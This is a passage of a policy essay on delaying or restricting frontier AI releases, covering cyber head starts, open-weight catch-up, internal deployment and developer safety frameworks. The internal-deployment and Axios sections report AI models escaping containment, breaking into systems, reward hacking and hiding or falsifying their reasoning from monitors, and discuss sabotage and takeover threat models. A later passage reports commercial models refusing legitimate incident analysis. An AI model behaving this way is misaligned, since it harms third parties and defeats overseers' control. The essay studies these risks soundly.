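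Delaying publication can be worthwhile even when sophisticated adversaries already have a substitute, because nobody can recall published weights. In Commey's basic case, this irreversibility causes a one-time loss of 0.38 units when the weights are published with safeguards. Commey discounts future losses at 35% a year, so the same loss a year later counts as only 0.27 units today. Waiting a year therefore reduces the loss by 0.11 units, even if defenders repair nothing. The delay also keeps the model from opportunistic attackers. These gains must exceed the benefits of wider access that the public loses in the meantime.

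Discounting makes a later loss count for less, but it does not prevent the loss. Someone who cares equally about harm this year and next would see no gain in postponing it. A better reason to delay an irreversible step is that people may learn something in the meantime that changes their decision.

### Waiting in order to learn

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argued in 2023 for adopting a transformative technology gradually when its damage may be irreversible. In their analysis, people learn over time whether the technology is harmful, regardless of how much they use it. Slow adoption therefore doesn't delay this learning, and it reduces the damage if the technology proves harmful.

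Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" but argues that some harms are discovered only when people use a technology. Waiting doesn't reveal those harms, and faster adoption can be the more careful choice because it reveals them sooner.

Gans uses a model with two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period and, with probability *μ*, damage *d* that is larger than *b*. Adopting fully in the first period reveals whether the damage is real. If society can then stop, the expected value is

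*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. Take *b* = 1, *d* = 3, *δ* = 0.9 and a 45% chance of damage. The first period has an expected loss of 0.35. But there is a 55% chance that the technology turns out to be safe and society can go on using it, which is worth about 0.50. Adoption is worthwhile overall, even though damage is quite likely.

If society can't stop, the damage continues in the second period and full adoption has an expected loss of about 0.67, so it is better not to adopt at all. At a 30% chance of damage, the best irreversible choice is partial adoption. Adopting at half scale is worth about 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption and 0.09 for waiting a period, because a partial trial may reveal the danger while limiting the damage that continues.

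Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible. Offering the model on the developer's own servers is easier to reverse because the developer can withdraw it, though withdrawal doesn't return stolen data. Gans's argument therefore supports a monitored public service more strongly than downloadable weights.

Project Glasswing was a partial trial of this kind. It showed that maintainers couldn't fix flaws nearly as fast as the model found them, which would have been hard to learn from laboratory tests alone. But the trial was limited to trusted defenders, so it revealed little about the main uncertainty, which was what attackers would do with the model.

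### How much the defenders repaired

Some results from Glasswing's partners were encouraging. In the project's first weeks, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic also reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Both companies had paid staff working on their own code.

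Repairs to open-source software are easier for outsiders to count. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the company's figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the dashboard gives those for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
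| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often at the maintainers' request, and some of these will be false alarms that need no patch. Anthropic also undercounts patches that maintainers don't announce.

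VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. By its count, Anthropic's public ledger added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. But the number of fixes on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629, so the ledger is probably missing many repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and found it partly justified and partly based on a misreading. Cornelißen adds that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

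The rise in duplicates listed in the ledger, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, is a more worrying sign for the head start. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, and in September Garrity had already found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of the duplicates may be Claude finding the same flaw twice. But if honest researchers can find these flaws without Mythos Preview, so can attackers, and keeping the model secret doesn't stop them from exploiting a flaw that stays in a queue for months.

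A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw is before everyone has installed the update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, so developers have less time between disclosing a flaw and facing attacks on it. Even if a maintainer does everything right, users could be exposed for the days or weeks before they update.

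Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion about where the difficulty lies. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it planned to shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-assisted findings to government and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

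### How soon other models caught up

The head start over other hosted models was very short. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Willison (2026) noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview and that anyone could already use it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish the simulated attack on a company.

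The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw the match as part of a trend in which models get better at cyberattacks through general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, every leading developer will reach the same level without trying to, and no single company can hold the capability back for long.

Epoch's broader index put Mythos Preview further ahead, so the two models may not have been equal at everything. A hosted rival also gives attackers equivalent capabilities only if they can get past its safeguards. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is a better test because its developer can't enforce safeguards.

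| Open-weight model | Time after Mythos Preview's announcement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks |
| Kimi K3 | 3½ months | Finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 months | Level with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks |

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable.

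Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was still well short of Mythos Preview's level in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never took full control of its target, while the leading models did so in about 20.

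Moonshot closed most of that gap by autumn. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi matched the June version of Anthropic's restricted model on networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model finished the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

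Restricting Mythos-class models therefore gave defenders about seven months before attackers could download something similar. This estimate is fairly rough because AISI compared the models at attacking networks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could still be worse at writing exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was largest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap on Epoch's index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Some attackers who download a model may also be unable to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for the earlier Kimi K3, so an amateur would probably have to pay someone else to host a model of that size.

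A well-staffed company can repair much of its own software in seven months. Volunteer maintainers clearly needed longer, as they had patched only 12% of what Anthropic reported to them.

### The cost to people without access

The fourth condition compares the harm avoided with what the public loses. The public went without Mythos Preview's help with ordinary programming and research for two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5. Defenders outside the Glasswing programme also could not use it. Glasswing later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, but many thousands of hospitals, councils and small firms that run their own software were not included.

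Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Commey, they first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but a developer that counted only the attacks its safeguards prevent would miss this kind of harm.

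A developer may not weigh these losses fairly. Restricted access protects its subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on it, while defenders without access bear much of the loss. Commey notes that a company may also do the opposite and publish weights to win users or undercut a competitor, leaving other people to deal with the misuse.

### What attack figures can show

Withholding one company's best model doesn't stop criminals from using AI, because they can download an open-weight model or buy access to a hosted one through an intermediary. A rise in AI-assisted attacks would therefore not by itself show that withholding had failed. Attackers might have done more damage if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

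VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws is just as hard to interpret. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck treats as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would produce the same low number, because defenders would have patched the flaws first. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar flaws that defenders did and didn't patch in time, and recording how long each group of attackers took to get a capable model.

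### Biological risks

The head-start argument is weaker for biology, because defence takes longer. Anthropic found that serious software flaws took an average of two weeks to patch after a maintainer received the report. The UK authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer. Defenders can also look for flaws in software before anyone attacks it, but they can't make a vaccine against a virus that nobody has designed yet.

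Defenders could still use the time in other ways. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers more carefully, and governments could improve ventilation, stockpile protective equipment and test sewage for unfamiliar viruses. Most of these measures take years. If defenders need two years on average and sophisticated adversaries need 13 months to find a substitute, a two-month window has only a 7% chance of success under Commey's formula.

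Equivalent models may also arrive early. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best closed models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Leading Chinese open models did about as well. An attacker with such a model would still need a laboratory and the skill to work in one, and those obstacles slow attackers much more in biology than in software.

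However, a biological attack could kill far more people than a cyberattack, which strengthens the case for restricting dangerous biological help. But a short delay may not be enough, because the same danger will exist when it ends if defenders can't be ready in a few months. Lasting limits on particular subjects, with exceptions for vetted researchers, would work better. They let a developer release the model's other capabilities while keeping opportunistic attackers from getting help with those subjects, even after more capable groups have found a substitute.

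## What happens when a model is kept inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it. Its staff can use it to write software, run experiments and, most importantly, build the next model. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. For those 15 weeks, Anthropic had help with programming and research that almost nobody else could buy.

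The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and the best one the public can use. People usually describe it in months, but Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the same number of months means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. If some measure of ability doubles every *d* months and the public is *g* months behind, the internal model is ahead by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*). With a three-month delay, the internal model is ahead by a factor of about 1.4 if ability doubles every six months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month.

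Companies also give their models more computing power than most customers pay for. In *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) describes an Anthropic research run in which an unreleased model generated 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. A subscriber paying $200 a month could generate about 3 million in that time. At the public price of Anthropic's top model, the run would have cost about $1,250. A small company could afford that much computing, but it couldn't buy access to the unreleased model.

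### Why the gap may widen

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

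The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that competitors could use a released model to catch up. Limited computing power was raised in ten. One participant reckoned that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by using that computing to serve customers instead. The reasons against expecting secrecy included that companies need revenue and investment, raised in ten interviews, and that governments might intervene, raised in seven.

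The sample was small and not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Since then, Anthropic has released three versions of Fable, so the need for revenue evidently still matters. But the company kept customers waiting for the first version, and it limits how much Fable helps them build competing models.

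Patel expects the incentive to release models to weaken. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work slows the next model, which may be worth far more to the company than extra sales of the current one.

Patel also thinks companies may fear a backlash over jobs. If every release clearly put another group of people out of work, a company could avoid the blame by using its best models in private. It would be withholding them because of job loss, but to protect itself rather than workers. This is a prediction. Patel sees no sign in the data that AI has automated any white-collar job from end to end, but expects it to begin doing so in a year or two.

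### Harm without a release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, which makes car safety testing a poor guide to AI. Manufacturers crash-test a car before they sell it because the main danger is to the people who will use it. Before an AI model is released, someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals its developer didn't intend, perhaps even during training. Testing the model just before release prevents none of this. Even if the company stops using the model, someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist.

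Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied internal deployment in more detail in 2025. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites its work on two dangers. A model could exploit its access to the company's weights and training systems, or a few insiders could gain great power without anyone outside noticing. The paper adds that a misaligned model could distort safety research, leave weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

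Unreleased models have already caused security incidents, including one at another company. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can …*, reports that the agent behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was an OpenAI prototype meant only for internal use. OpenAI deactivated it. In the same month, OpenAI reported that another internal model had escaped its closed working environment and posted material publicly, against its instructions. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

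Secrecy also removes one way that mistakes get corrected. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and that nothing similar happens with internal use. For example, protests from users quickly made Anthropic drop its plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers. If Anthropic made a similarly bad decision about an internal model, outsiders couldn't protest until someone told them about it.

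Companies could tell outsiders about their internal models without releasing them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose, among other things, how much of their internal computing goes to these models, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

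This would give outsiders a fair idea of how wide the gap is, but not the benefit of using the model. They would also have to trust the company's selection of facts unless someone independent could check it. Dario Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, when he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

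### The case against delaying only the public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, appeared in summer 2026. Anthropic was then still withholding Mythos, and the US government had restricted Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The essay is mainly about two disasters, one in which an AI takes control of society for its own ends and one in which it does so for a single person or small group. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

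1. A company first uses a new model internally, where it helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The goals of the model that does this research determine the goals of the successor.
3. Once a successor is capable of taking over, people are unlikely to be able to keep it from the public until it is safe.
4. Meanwhile, a wide internal-public gap leaves society uninformed and concentrates the best AI in a few hands.
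5. Delaying only the public release therefore comes too late to prevent a takeover, and makes other things worse.

The first premise describes what companies already do. Anthropic reported that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development.

The second premise is too strong for current models. People still choose most of what goes into a new model, and Anthropic's staff considered Mythos Preview weak at vague, week-long tasks. The premise would be much more plausible for a model that did nearly all of the research. But a model that does less might still influence its successor by generating training data or writing code that nobody checks closely.

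The essay gives several reasons for the third premise. A very capable model might appear safe in tests, or anticipate and outmanoeuvre people's attempts to restrain it. Competition would push companies or countries to release something so useful. The model might also escape, or someone might steal and release it. These are predictions about systems that don't exist yet. The essay illustrates them with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI that has fully automated AI research builds a misaligned successor, and company and government leaders soon defer to it.

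For the fourth premise, the essay argues that people can't prepare for abilities they haven't seen, and that public access lets more people use AI to do safety research, work out what is true and coordinate with each other. This premise matters even if the two before it are wrong, because it applies to models that could never take over anything.

The argument's weak point is that releasing a model sooner doesn't by itself make its internal use safer. A company could release a model and start using it to build its successor the same day. Public use helps only if users find a problem and the company or a government acts on it before the successor exists. A footnote partly addresses this by suggesting that companies release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research. Similarly, the essay's main recommendation is that companies shouldn't delay public release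 unless they also slow development and internal use.

### Misuse and rivals

The essay takes misuse seriously as an objection and concludes that delaying release probably reduces misuse for weeks or months, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is probably harmful in the longer run. When a model is public, people can see what misuse looks like and more of them can defend against it. If the worst future weapons come from technologies that a superhuman AI invents, general preparedness will matter more than a few months' protection against today's attacks.

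A company could instead always keep its public models well behind its best ones, so that defenders have better models than attackers. According to the essay, this might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline. If the public models ever improved suddenly, society would also be less prepared than if they had improved steadily.

The essay tentatively says that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. But attacks on hospitals or power companies can do enormous damage without being a global catastrophe. The essay also doesn't weigh in any detail the head start that the restriction gave defenders.

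According to the essay, faster AI research by rivals is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. Competitors can use a public model in their own research or train on its outputs. Everyone then reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, and the leading company loses some of the lead it might have used to work on safety. The essay's guess is still that release does more good than harm, and it suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has tried to do.

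That safeguard weakens the argument about concentrated power. According to the essay, the ability to build better AI matters most to who ends up in control. If the public model refuses such work, people can still use it for help with their accounts and software, but only its maker can use AI to build better AI.

Delaying release could also be a first step towards slowing development itself. The essay describes this as very possible and says that people who support a delay for that reason should admit it, at least to themselves. It is tentative throughout and, by its own account, far from confident that policies that delay release do net harm.

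### Making the company wait too

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed limits on how quickly companies use AI to improve AI. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a small limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström considers the promise hopelessly inadequate.

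A waiting period does not narrow the gap between internal and public models if the company keeps its model secret while it waits. Patel therefore proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. A company in a hurry would then have a strong reason to finish the safeguards it needs for release, because delaying them would delay its own research.

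Patel argues that a company which doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build the next one. This is right if the worry is that the model will deceive or disobey people, but less convincing if the worry is misuse. An obedient model that is very good at attacking software is dangerous if strangers can use it, but much less so if only a few vetted employees can. Patel would let companies release a version with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable, which largely meets this objection. But the public would then be testing a model with some of its abilities blocked, while the staff worked with all of them.

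### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported on a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the article, many employees no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources, who said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

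The sources gave two technical reasons. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people watching.

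Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option was to use future frontier models only internally, and perhaps sell products based on them. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, citing the delay in training a recent model as evidence. Anthropic's answer is close to METR's 2025 argument. It also counts against restricting models to internal use, since the models that frightened employees were already internal.

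This report supports only limited conclusions. Two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than those who aren't worried. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Without the models' names or test results, outsiders can't tell whether "impossible to control" means that a model occasionally broke a rule or that it regularly defeated its safeguards.

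Some critics suspect that these warnings are publicity. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complains that Anthropic called a model too dangerous and then just added guardrails and sold it, and that some of the same people did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. This is a fair reason to doubt that "too dangerous to release" means a model will never be released. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, so selling Fable did not contradict its warning. The November claims also seem unlikely to be publicity, since they came from staff who accused their own executives of neglecting safety.

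The best evidence for the employees' account doesn't depend on anonymous sources. OpenAI has acknowledged that an unreleased model was behind the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has cut its evaluations off from the internet. These facts make it believable that the companies have trouble controlling their internal models, but they don't establish that the problem is as bad as the most worried employees think.

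### Who benefits from a hidden model

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and the launch partners were mostly very large companies. A small bank that had written its own software got no comparable help finding flaws in that software. The inequality was smaller for shared software, because a repair to Linux or Firefox protects everyone who installs it.

Glasswing's partners could use the model only for security, so it did not give them cheap labour. Only Anthropic was free to use it for all kinds of work, and its technical staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A similar advantage in other industries could be worth a great deal, and a company that kept its best model secret could profit from it by selling the finished work.

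Suppose an employer pays a bookkeeper $4,000 a month, and a model can do the same work at a running cost of $400. If the developer sells access to the model for $1,000, the employer saves $3,000 and the developer earns $600. If the developer keeps the model and sells finished accounts for $3,500, the bookkeeper still loses the job, but the employer saves $500 and the developer earns $3,100.

The developer could try charging $3,500 for access, but it also needs students and small charities as customers, and any customer could use the model to offer cheaper bookkeeping. By selling only the results, the developer can charge each industry roughly what the work is worth there. Competition would limit this, because a rival with an equivalent model could sell either the bookkeeping or access to the model for less. The worrying case is therefore a single company with a long lead. Field and colleagues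 found that the concerns their participants raised most often included concentration of power and AI progress speeding up out of public view.

Companies may also find it safer to sell a model's results than access to the model itself. Competitors can't easily copy a model they can't query, and thieves or terrorists can't ask it for help. Mills says some people favour this solution, in which frontier models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

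The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is the best example of how a model kept inside the company can still benefit people outside it. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis, after people had failed for more than 150 years. Because the proof was published, mathematicians who will never use that version of Claude can check it, learn from it and build on it. Anthropic's announcement also gave the public some idea of what its internal models could do, though it did not narrow the gap between those models and the ones available to the public.

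But Anthropic decided which problem to work on. A mathematician outside the company who had spent years on a different conjecture could not use the model on it, and now has to compete with people who can. Most useful work also can't be shared the way a theorem can. A finished set of accounts helps one business, and someone trying to understand a medical letter needs an answer about that letter. A company that releases only results will tend to choose famous problems and rich customers, and leave out millions of small tasks that aren't worth its attention.

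### Whether selected outside access is enough

Supplying a model to selected outsiders might seem a good compromise, giving society most of the benefits with less risk. *Beware delaying public deployment* says in a footnote that it misses most of them, but doesn't explain how it reached this guess. The answer depends on which benefit one has in mind:

| Benefit | What a limited programme provides |
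|---|---|
| Repairs to critical software | A great deal, if the programme includes the people who maintain it |
| Independent safety research | Some, if researchers may publish unfavourable results |
| Warning to governments | Some, through briefings and official tests |
| Evidence about misuse by strangers | Almost none |
| Public awareness of what AI can do | Little |
| Help with ordinary work | None, under Glasswing's terms |

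Selected access works best for finding software flaws, because a few hundred organisations maintain much of the software everyone else depends on. It can also work for safety research, which depends more on skilled people with deep access than on large numbers of people. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. A full public release would have been a poor substitute, because an ordinary subscriber could not have done that testing.

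The claim fails badly for ordinary usefulness. No safeguard intervened in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. In those sessions, people were using the model for things Anthropic was willing to let anyone do, and Glasswing had provided none of this. Sessions are only a rough measure of value, since one repaired flaw in a power grid may matter more than thousands of rewritten emails. People without access to Mythos could use older models in the meantime, so they lost only the improvement over those models.

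A company could widen access without opening the model to everyone, for example by admitting universities, small businesses and public services and letting them use it for any lawful work. Society would get more of the model's ordinary benefits and better evidence of how it performs. The programme would also be harder to police, because every new organisation brings employees who might misuse the model or share their access. Whoever runs the programme would still decide which hospitals and laboratories get the best available help and which have to wait.

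## How developers weigh usefulness against risk before release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether its benefits justify the harm it might do, often within weeks and on incomplete evidence. The largest companies describe how they decide in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, as Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

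### From tests to a decision

Developers first test what a model can do. They often use a version that rarely refuses, to learn what an attacker who got past the safeguards could achieve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), testers also give the model the best tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to make the same model do more.

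To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biology PhDs to plan catastrophic biological attacks, then assessed whether the plans would work. Every plan had a critical flaw, whereas leading experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model made existing experts more effective but could not replace their judgement.

If a model is capable of serious harm, the developer tests the safeguards. OpenAI's framework lists three reasons why malicious users might fail. The model may refuse them and resist attempts to get around the refusal, monitoring may catch them before they do much harm, or only trustworthy people may have access. Anthropic relied mostly on trusted access when it gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, and on blocking and monitoring when it released Fable 5 to everyone. Developers therefore have to choose the safeguards and the form of release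 together, because protections that are too weak for the general public may be good enough for 50 vetted companies.

The developer then estimates the risk that remains. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt something harmful on its own, and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It considers six ways this could happen, including sabotage of safety research, corruption of a future model's training data and escape from the company's control, and concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

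Anthropic did not put numbers on these judgements. In an invented example, if the chance of an attempt is 1 in 100 and the chance that it succeeds is 1 in 20, the overall risk is 1 in 2,000. Both estimates depend partly on how the model behaves in tests, so they could be too low if it recognised the tests and hid what it could do. If the actual chance of an attempt were 1 in 10 and the chance of success 1 in 2, the risk would be 1 in 20, a hundred times higher.

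Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company can add safeguards and test the model again, release it to fewer people, or withhold it.

### Who makes the decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision. They then report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors.

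At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, when it published a separate one for legal compliance.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but its governance section thin.

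| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| What the company has to conclude | The benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The remaining risk is acceptable |
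| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | An unnamed governance function |
| Outside review | Required for some reports on models that can automate AI research | When the company thinks it is warranted and feasible | Where the company thinks it is appropriate |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make the final decision on whether to release a model are also responsible for the company's revenue. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. This would take little effort, and directors are less directly responsible for meeting sales targets.

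OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track also help explain why its framework has no threshold for lost jobs. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Mass unemployment could easily cost that much. But the harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and job losses would probably fail that test because they build up over time and governments can compensate workers. OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework in 2025 because persuasion did not meet the criteria.

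### Anthropic's move away from fixed thresholds

Anthropic's early policies were sets of if-then rules. For example, if a model could significantly help people make biological weapons, the company had to put specific protections in place before releasing it, and had to stop if it couldn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

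Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it can't meet the stricter standards for more capable models. Those standards, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing the weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it promises to maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse.

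In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't keep the world safe by pausing alone. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old rules also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive protections or a pause. It had also become hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling this out for one threshold with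 Claude Opus 4.6 had required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The argument against stopping alone can be right even though any company that wants to keep selling its models could use it. Williams and Freund think stopping alone is a real problem, and that Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many believed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

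Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but later became more positive, because they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will probably get much less attention.

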